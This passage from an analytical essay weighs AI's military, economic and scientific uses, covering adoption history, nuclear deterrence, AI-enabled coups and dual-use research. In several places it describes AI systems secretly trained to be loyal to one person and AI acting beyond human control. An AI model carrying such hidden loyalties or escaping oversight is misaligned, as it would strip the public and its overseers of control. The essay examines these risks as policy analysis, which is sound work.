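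They also predict who will gain, in what they call the industrial dependency hypothesis. Most uses of a general-purpose technology are civilian, so most of the engineers, suppliers and know-how are too. Armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology should therefore benefit most.

People at the time badly misjudged what electricity would do. Popular writers expected electric rays that could destroy armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who promoted electricity in the navy and had more than 130 patents and inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Within about a decade, radio was essential to ships at war. Other early uses of electricity included searchlights that guarded harbours and director firing, a system that let one officer aim and fire all of a ship's big guns together.

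Even the quickest services took years to adopt such inventions widely. Ding and Dafoe give these dates:

| Invention | First military use | Widespread adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900, British fleet | 1914, Britain |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | 1938, Germany |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s, Britain | 1914, half the British battle fleet |

The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Captains had been masters of their ships once out of sight of land, and senior officers did not want a device that let headquarters give them orders.

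The indirect effect came through factories. Electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919, and they made mass production much easier. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Wartime spending caused much of that increase, but factories could not have raised output so much without cheap power.

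### Britain and Russia compared

If the hypothesis is right, Britain should have gained more from electricity than Russia did, because Britain's electrical industry was far stronger. Russia only reached Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person in 1930. It had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported essential parts, which became unavailable when war broke out.

The Russian armed forces quickly saw the military value of electricity. They paid for research, trained scientists, developed good electric mines and, in 1904, were the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle. But in August 1914, one of the two Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their radio messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners. Britain, by contrast,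 broke German codes and tracked German submarines by their radio signals.

Russia was also poorer than Britain, so its poverty, rather than its electrical industry, could explain the difference. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare the two countries' submarines, a new technology of the same period with few civilian uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. They argue that because Russia nearly kept up in submarines, its poverty and military culture can't fully explain its failure with electricity.

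The comparison is clever but not conclusive. A country can build 18 good submarines with a few skilled shipyards, while an army of millions needs radios and trained operators everywhere. Russia may have failed to equip its army because that task was bigger and more expensive, whatever the technology. Its weak industrial base also hurt the submarines, which depended on German engines. Ding and Dafoe accept that a single case can't establish a general rule.

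If, as their theory holds, much of a general-purpose technology's military value comes through industry, then automating ordinary work, which Erdil and Barnett rank first, is also a major source of military power. A country that automated its factories, shipyards and repair depots might gain more from AI than one with slightly better drones.

### Does the inventor or the best user get ahead?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding extends the argument from armies to whole economies. He argues that a country's rise depends most on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy. Many scholars have thought instead that a country rises by being first to dominate the newest industries and collecting the profits. Ding tests the two views on three industrial revolutions.

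Ding attributes Britain's early lead more to the use of iron machinery across many trades than to its cotton mills. In the late nineteenth century Germany was ahead in chemistry, but the United States rose fastest because its manufacturers widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake their country. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because American businesses of all kinds made better use of computers. In each case the winner was good at training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Applied to AI, the theory favours the country with the most people able to adapt a model to a hospital, a warehouse or a supply depot, even if a rival has the best model.

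Michael Horowitz (2018) and Daniel Drezner (2019) expect the spread of AI to help countries that are behind. They argue that if businesses develop AI and sell it everywhere, other armed forces can obtain it quickly and the leader's advantage will shrink. Ding and Dafoe reply that obtaining a technology is not the same as putting it to wide use, since buying a dynamo did not electrify an army. The war in Ukraine offers some support to both sides. Ukraine and Russia began using AI guidance in drones within a short time of each other, as Horowitz would expect, but Ukraine has kept an advantage with help from Western partners and more than 200 domestic companies developing AI drones.

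Ding's claim that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them is also open to dispute. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined, which suggests that China has spread this technology very successfully. And if AI could speed up its own development enough, the first inventor might gain a large lead before anyone had time to adopt the technology widely. None of Ding's three cases included an invention that could speed up its own development.

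### Lindsay on judgement and institutions

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech and the economist Avi Goldfarb, explains why armies may find AI harder to use than businesses do. It divides a decision into parts. AI supplies predictions, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank, but someone must also supply data and judge which outcomes matter and how much. As predictions become easier to get, good data and sound judgement become more valuable, just as cheap cars make roads more valuable.

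How far an army can automate a task therefore depends on both.

| | Judgement is clear | Judgement is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Full automation can work, as in routine supply and administration | People and AI work together, as in intelligence analysis |
| Poor data | Automation is premature and may be dangerous | People must decide, as in strategy and command |

Lindsay developed the point about institutions in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023–24). Commercial AI succeeds partly because peaceful societies provide shared rules, stable markets and plentiful records. War disrupts all of these. The enemy also hides, lies and changes tactics, which makes old data misleading. An army that relies on AI will need more people to check data, update systems and settle disagreements about aims.

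The Iran war fits this account. Maven could produce targets quickly, but outdated data may have contributed to the deaths at Minab, and the choice of targets could not make up for an unclear strategy. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) argued in the war's second week that the technology did not reduce the need for human judgement. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise says analysts should learn when to question a machine's recommendation.

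Ukraine's drones fit Lindsay's argument less well. Data from a jammed battlefield is poor, yet automation there has become more useful each year. Engineers managed this by giving the software one narrow job, to reach a type of target that people had already decided to attack. Lindsay's argument is strongest for command and planning, and it leaves room for AI to take over many small tasks.

### Can AI spread faster than electricity did?

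Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s. Electricity took about 40 years to have its main effect on industry, and on the same timetable AI's largest military effects would come around the 2050s. They add in a footnote that general-purpose technologies may be taking less time to raise productivity.

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electric motors did. A drone can receive better software overnight, without the rebuilding that factories needed to use electric motors well. The cheapest guidance module from Azhnyuk's company costs $150. Rivals also copy AI quickly. The AI Security Institute found that in 2025 models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber skills, and that the gap had since narrowed. It warned, however, that the downloadable models might not match the latest jumps. AI can also do some of the work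 that slows adoption, such as connecting old computer systems and writing instructions for staff.

Adoption has still been slow where people and institutions have to change. More than eight years passed between Maven's first use in the field and its approval as a permanent programme, while the underlying AI improved enormously. Most American businesses still don't use AI, so it has barely begun to affect military power indirectly, through industry. Ding and Dafoe warned against assuming that armed forces will adopt a technology as fast as engineers improve it, and so far they seem to be right.

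AI's early military successes are consistent with the theory's timetable, because electricity had early successes too. Navies were using searchlights within about 15 years of the first practical dynamos. A better test will be whether major armed forces have reorganised supply, repairs, planning and arms production around AI by the mid-2030s. That would be some 20 years earlier than the timetable based on electricity predicts, so the theory would be wrong about timing even if it were right about everything else.

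How quickly AI changes military power probably depends on how much else has to change with it. Cyberattacks need little more than a model and computing power, so they could alter the balance between states within a few years. Drone guidance needs a factory and some training, and it spread in about two years. A whole army changes much more slowly, which would put AI's full effect on war well after 2036, the latest date in Amodei's forecast for medicine. That effect could come sooner if AI produced a single capability as powerful as the atomic bomb, which the United States used in war less than seven years after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission.

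## Could a military lead in AI settle the long-run future?

Slow adoption usually gives a country's rivals time to catch up. The best argument for ranking military uses first is that AI might one day leave rivals too little time, letting a state or a small group gain so much power that nobody could ever take it back. That state or group would then decide how everyone else used AI, including in medicine. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to such a takeover, and experts disagree about whether AI could overcome it.

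### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world.

A country with such an advantage may not use it. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out that the United States did not exploit its early monopoly on nuclear weapons. Its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war. The example is only mildly reassuring, because the United States had few bombs (about 50 in 1948) and might not have been able to dominate the world if it had tried.

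A military lead in AI would settle the long-run future only if whoever held it could keep it. Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, soldiers and officials changed sides, or a foreign power defeated them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove all three causes. AI systems could go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death, AI police would not change sides, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. The argument is about what may become possible, and nobody can test it yet. If it is right, a military use of AI could determine how people live for as long as humanity exists, which a late cure for cancer could not.

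### A sudden new weapon

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a US Senate subcommittee about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level or greater ability across a wide range of mental work. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, listed these:

- Wonder weapons: a sudden invention gives whoever has it first a decisive military lead.
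- Systemic shifts: AI changes the basis of military power, for example by favouring those who search over those who hide.
- Empowered non-experts: AI teaches amateurs to make dangerous weapons.
- Artificial entities: an AI system acts on its own in the world, perhaps beyond human control.
- Instability: the race to build AGI itself makes war more likely.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not use its own networks to strike back. OpenAI's models have since taken over the hardest simulated company network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which makes the idea more plausible. But that was one network with nobody defending it, and a wonder weapon would have to disable thousands of different networks at once. Mitre also notes that, as Ding argues, adopting a military technology has mattered more in the past than inventing it.

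Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a sudden lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to automate AI research and make a decade of progress in a year or less. This would produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Superintelligence would then speed up weapons research in the same way, so a lead of a year or two in AI could become a lead of decades in weapons. Aschenbrenner compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with far better technology lost about 300 soldiers, roughly half of them outside combat, and killed tens of thousands of Iraqis.

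The argument depends on how far research effort can replace computing power, which is the unknown σ in the formula for AI research. If chips limit progress, AI might give its owner a lead of a few years instead of decades. New weapons also need testing and factories. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so its defeat doesn't show that a technological lead can overcome nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could find nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missiles and sabotage them with swarms of tiny drones.

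### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant by getting much richer than the rest of the world. Tom Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At present, a country that is twice as rich as another stays twice as rich if both grow at the same rate. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

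Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose country A starts with twice the output of country B, and at first A grows by 4 per cent a year and B by 2 per cent.

| Years | Output of A | Output of B | A's output divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
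| 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 24 | 50.0 | 1.9 | 26.0 |

In year 25 the formula gives A infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real history.

Trade makes countries grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Davidson also thinks the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

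Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can grow quickly by copying the leader's inventions, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

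Even then, wealth might not be enough. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea, yet can rarely coerce it on matters it cares about. A much richer country would still have to find a way round its rivals' nuclear weapons.

### Seizing power at home

Nuclear weapons offer no protection against a takeover from inside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes this danger. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many people's help, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament. Someone who controlled AI soldiers and officials would need far fewer helpers.

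Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this could happen in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey the head of state rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to one person, and those systems could later spread through the government and the army. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, break into networks and design weapons.

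Armies have been slow to adopt AI, so a coup carried out by AI soldiers is probably a long way off. Secret loyalties are a nearer problem, because someone could plant them in an AI system years before an army relied on it. A coup in the country that led the world in AI would be especially dangerous. Forethought notes that the coup's leaders could use their control of the economy to stop technology from leaking abroad, which would make it easier to outgrow other countries.

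Amodei has similar worries. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest danger, but he also worries about democracies and AI companies, one of which he runs. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He adds that several powers could each use AI to repress their own people permanently, even if none of them could defeat the others. So a balance of power between states would not be enough to keep people free.

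### What a first strike would have to achieve

A state that wants to dominate nuclear-armed rivals by force has to overcome their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. It could destroy the weapons before launch, block the launch order, or shoot the missiles down. The table summarises how Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI might help the attacker, and how the defender could respond.

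| Target | How AI could help the attacker | How the defender could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar to pick out faint traces | Quieter submarines, jamming, decoys that play recorded submarine noise |
| Mobile missiles on lorries | Search huge numbers of satellite images and intercepted signals | Netting, dummy launchers, moving at night or under cloud |
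| Command systems | Break into networks, blind warning satellites, track mobile command posts | Separate backup networks, deep bunkers, standing orders to retaliate |
| Missiles in flight | Tell warheads from decoys, design cheaper interceptors | More missiles and decoys, nuclear torpedoes, smuggled bombs |

If a country had 300 warheads, a surprise attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them would still leave 15. If each of those reached a different American city and killed 300,000 people, 4.5 million would die, more than three times the number of Americans who have died in all US wars. A missile defence system with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would have only a 21 per cent chance of stopping all 15 (0.9 to the power of 15).

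The risk to the attacker can also be much worse than an average of 15 surviving warheads suggests. Suppose the 300 warheads are on six submarines, with 50 on each, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking any one of them. On average, 15 warheads still survive. But the chance of sinking all six submarines is only 74 per cent, so about one time in four, at least 50 warheads would survive. This assumes that each submarine's fate is independent of the others', but a trick that fooled the attacker's software once might save all six.

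Strategists disagree about how much it matters to destroy most of an arsenal. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, 15 surviving warheads are enough to deter any sane leader, so destroying 95 per cent of an arsenal rather than 90 gains nothing. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If they are right, AI could give a country real leverage long before that country could disarm a rival completely. Winter-Levy regards how much damage a country will accept as a political question that cannot be settled by advances in technology.

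### The case that deterrence will hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, mainly because an attacker would have to succeed at everything at once and couldn't rehearse. Nuclear submarines are hard to find because oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

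Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear attack destroys the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. An attacker might disrupt all this with malware, but couldn't test the malware on the real networks without seeming to start a war.

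Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Lalwani cites, adds that AI can help the side that is hiding. Software that recognises missile launchers in photographs can show engineers which decoys look most convincing. Suppose a country has 100 real launchers and 10,000 cheap decoys. If an attacker's AI spots 99 of the real launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the decoys for launchers, the attacker has 199 targets. If the defender improves the decoys until they fool the software 20 per cent of the time, the attacker has 2,099 targets, which still leaves out one real launcher and is more than the roughly 1,770 nuclear warheads the United States had deployed in early 2025. Geist also suspects that some of these search problems may be too hard for any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

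All this assumes that defenders have time to respond, which they haven't always had. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, before the Soviet Union adapted, though it never came close to being able to sink them all at once. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress in AI could open a more dangerous gap. A country that filled the sea with sensors would alert its rivals, but better software for analysing data it already collects might give them no warning.

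### The case that a large lead could break it

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has so far been too expensive rather than impossible. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what each side must spend to counter the other's latest move. If it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, missile defence is uneconomic. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects that by the mid-2030s a large lead in AI could cut a country's costs of developing and making military equipment about tenfold.

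That country could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would find mobile launchers and look for the faint wakes of submarines. Satellites with lasers would detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow the ones they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the attack. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons, because they would need much smaller warheads. He estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions.

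The saving is less certain than the list of projects suggests. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies and found that R&D and office work made up roughly 49 to 69 per cent of their spending. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a tenfold saving, most of the remaining reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. This is possible, since a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 while its parts cost a few thousand. But suppliers would have to automate too.

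Pimpale's missile defence example depends on an even larger saving, a hundredfold drop in the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the side firing the missile could still add cheap decoys. The leader's rivals also have to stay far behind in AI for years, or their own costs will fall too, but downloadable models have usually followed the best ones within a year.

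Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore have the better argument about Russia and China over the next decade, unless AI research starts to accelerate rapidly. Smaller arsenals could become vulnerable sooner. North Korea has perhaps 50 warheads, and Britain usually keeps only one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker would have much less to find.

Amodei also raises the possibility that an attacker could avoid giving its victim a clear reason to use nuclear weapons. A government might be unwilling to start a nuclear war over a drone invasion, even if it was losing. Propaganda and surveillance might let a foreign power take control so gradually that there was never an obvious moment to retaliate. Nuclear weapons have always been poor protection against threats like these. Nobody has shown that AI could conquer a large country this way, but better bunkers and quieter submarines wouldn't prevent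 it.

### War caused by fear of losing deterrence

Governments may act long before anyone knows whether a rival's AI can disarm them. Pimpale expects countries that feel threatened to build more weapons, decide faster and rely more on launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack rather than after the first explosion. These steps make a surprise attack harder but an accidental war more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that a government worried about its communications might let junior officers launch missiles on their own authority. Mitre warned the Senate that what countries believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes papers on whether the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous.

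Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to respond to the danger by staying ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they think rivals would not allow this. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.) They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which new weapons let a state overpower its rivals but don't neutralize their nuclear arsenals, from a "strategic monopoly", in which even nuclear weapons no longer restrain it. A state with such a monopoly could impose lasting totalitarian rule, so other states would have strong reason to stop any state from gaining one.

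"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence. Sabotage would start with covert interference, then escalate to cyberattacks and, if necessary, physical attacks on data centres. Data centres are easy to threaten because they are large, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. One possible trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

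Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the United States or China could get a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn months into a huge gap. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could react. They answer that most projections have it lasting months or years. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND fear that bad intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame the AI race, which they think would push countries towards sabotage with or without a deterrence plan. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, like Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or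 copying its rivals' work.

They are probably right that the race creates most of the danger, but their trigger would be hard to see from outside. Anthropic estimates that Claude's share of the company's AI research rose steeply during 2026. That share could reach 90 per cent or more without any event that a foreign spy agency could identify. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies another weakness. If companies learn to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left will be a missile attack, and a standoff that depends on missiles is very unstable.

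### Amodei's "entente"

Amodei, the best-known advocate of AI's medical benefits, also wants democracies to have a military lead. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead in powerful AI by securing its chip supply, building quickly, and delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain clear military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy to promote democracy (the "carrot"). Eventually, even its worst adversaries might find it better to accept the offer than to compete. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period when democracy seemed to have won.

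The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the idea, arguing in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it would harm even America's own security. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, so the winner of the race could still lose control of the AI it built. Amodei takes that risk seriously too. By 2026 he was arguing that restrictions on chips could give democracies a lead of a few years, and that they should use part of it to build AI more carefully.

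The entente could also cause the kind of war it is meant to prevent. China would have good reason to see a coalition seeking lasting military superiority as a threat to its survival, even if the coalition promised to share medicines. Using medicines as a reward is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's concern for patients in poor countries, because if a poor country refused the coalition's terms, its patients would wait longer for treatment.

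Amodei expects AI's greatest benefits to come from health, but he thinks democracies need the upper hand by the time powerful AI arrives. These positions are consistent because he ranks medicine first by its benefits and military strength first in time. He expects AI to favour health by its nature but sees no strong reason to expect the same for peace or democracy, which he thinks people will have to fight for.

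Researchers need not wait for a military victory before they look for cures, and Amodei never suggests they should. Losing the contest could lead to a world dictatorship, which might still cure cancer because its rulers would want treatment too. But it could refuse treatment to anyone who opposed it, and a nuclear war before it took power could destroy the laboratories, factories and hospitals that the cures depend on. So even someone who values AI only for its medical benefits has good reason to care who controls its military uses.

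## Can scientific and medical uses be kept apart from military ones?

A ranking of AI's uses is most helpful if people can promote one use without promoting the others. They often can with finished products. Software that reads mammograms, for example, doesn't help an army find missile launchers. This is much harder with the general models and scientific discoveries behind such products, because hospitals and armies use the same ones.

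### General and narrow models

Dual use means that the same knowledge or tool can serve both peaceful and harmful or military ends. Harmful and military uses only partly overlap. A rule that kept AI away from armed forces would block its use in developing a vaccine for soldiers, which is military but harms nobody, and would not stop a terrorist from using it to spread a disease.

General models are unusually dual-use because developers train them on material from nearly every field. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper, notes that the best models tend to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. Customers of every kind then use them. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks (Kara, *OpenAI-DoW Deal*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets some limits, including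 a ban on using the models to spy on Americans at home. Such terms restrict how a customer may use a model without changing its abilities.

A narrow model, which does one kind of task, may serve only one domain, depending on what it produces. A model that reads mammograms produces an assessment of one patient, whereas a drug-design model produces molecules, some of which are poisons. In 2022 the drug designer Fabio Urbina and his colleagues had their own software design toxic compounds as a test. Within six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

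Urbina and colleagues made none of these molecules. Predictions about poisons can be wrong, as predictions about drugs can, and a computer-designed molecule is still far from being a weapon. But anyone who can predict toxicity well enough to avoid it can also search for toxic molecules, so drug designers could prevent this use of their software only by making it worse at designing safe drugs.

### Faster science and the submarine example

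Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American security officials and researchers about how AI might change relations between states. They conclude that the largest effects will probably be indirect, with faster science as one of the main causes. Defence plans assume that science will advance at a familiar pace. That pace has depended on human researchers, who are scarce, expensive and fairly easy for other countries to observe. If AI removes that dependence, weapons and defences that governments expect to last for decades could become obsolete much sooner.

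Civilian inventions have changed warfare before. Clockmakers developed the marine chronometer for merchant shipping, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Quinine helped European armies conquer the tropics by treating malaria in their soldiers. Its military use was also its ordinary medical use, so the two would have been hard to keep apart.

Pruet and colleagues illustrate the danger with undersea sensing. If AI made this field advance ten times faster from 2030, by 2040 it would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States is building 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and the last should retire in the 2080s. Before that last submarine had gone on its first patrol, sensors would be about 50 years ahead of any the fleet was expected to face.

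Civilian research could lead to such sensors. Scientists are using AI to look for superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance) that work at higher temperatures than today's. These could make hospital MRI scanners cheaper to run. Whatever their discoverers intended, the same materials could also make it practical to deploy very sensitive magnetic detectors at sea to find submarines, whose metal hulls slightly disturb the Earth's magnetic field.

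Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold speed-up and do not forecast whether or when it will happen. But Amodei expects the same speed-up in biology. It would be odd to accept it for biology, where researchers must wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, and rule it out for sensors, which need no human trials.

A different weakness of the example is that only one side gets better. Faster science should also help submarines to hide. The hunters would still have some advantage, since a navy can replace its sensors every few years but keeps a submarine for about 40. But they would have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. Ding and Dafoe found something similar for electricity.

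### The Haber–Bosch process

Another of their examples is the raw material for fertiliser and explosives. Before the First World War, both depended heavily on saltpetre, a nitrogen-rich mineral that came mostly from Chile. The German chemist Fritz Haber worked out how to make ammonia using nitrogen from the air, and Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process, which began operating in 1913. When war cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre the next year, German factories used ammonia to make explosives instead.

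Pruet and colleagues cite the process as a discovery that freed a country from an import and so slowly upset alliances and the balance of power. They suggest AI could do something similar by finding substitutes for rare earth elements, which are used in both electric cars and guided missiles.

The Haber–Bosch process also produces nitrogen fertiliser, which Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 supported nearly half the world's population. A historian can therefore rank food far above explosives among the uses of synthetic ammonia. But in 1913 nobody could have had the fertiliser without the explosives, because both began with the same ammonia.

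### Weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet

In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues also listed breakthroughs in code-breaking among the advances that could upset relations between states. Such advances arrived within the year.

Much of internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but extremely hard to solve. For example, two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. If somebody finds a fast enough way to solve such a problem, the encryption built on it fails, even if nobody has stolen a password or made a mistake.

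In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies will switch their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

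The US National Security Agency had already told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the same switch (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). It warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A hospital that switches in 2028 will protect its new records, but not any that someone copied in 2026.

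The same kind of ability produced both these findings and AI's famous proofs, and nobody has shown how to train a model that excels at number theory but cannot find flaws in codes. Developers can still choose what to publish. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two earlier attacks because they did not affect any system in use. Keeping the December findings secret gives defenders time, but perhaps not much, since two companies found weaknesses independently and others may follow.

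The same ability also helps defenders. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that AI became good at code-breaking at about the best possible time, because the world is now choosing new cryptographic standards. Those that survive attack by AI will deserve more trust. Green's argument holds only if AI does not break all the candidates.

### A trial with 153 novices

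Biology raises the same problem, but doing harm with it takes practical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could supply that skill. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that represent the work of producing a virus. The virus was a harmless type that doctors use in gene therapy.

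Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, but if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 per cent of the time. AI users also tended to get further through each task before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

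The headline result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial therefore suggests that a very large benefit from 2025 models is unlikely, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

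The trial also doesn't show what newer models can do. The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which often gave them wrong genetic sequences. Today's models are far more capable, and people have had more practice using them. The trial left out trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. But it gave every participant an equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

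### Where developers place their models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

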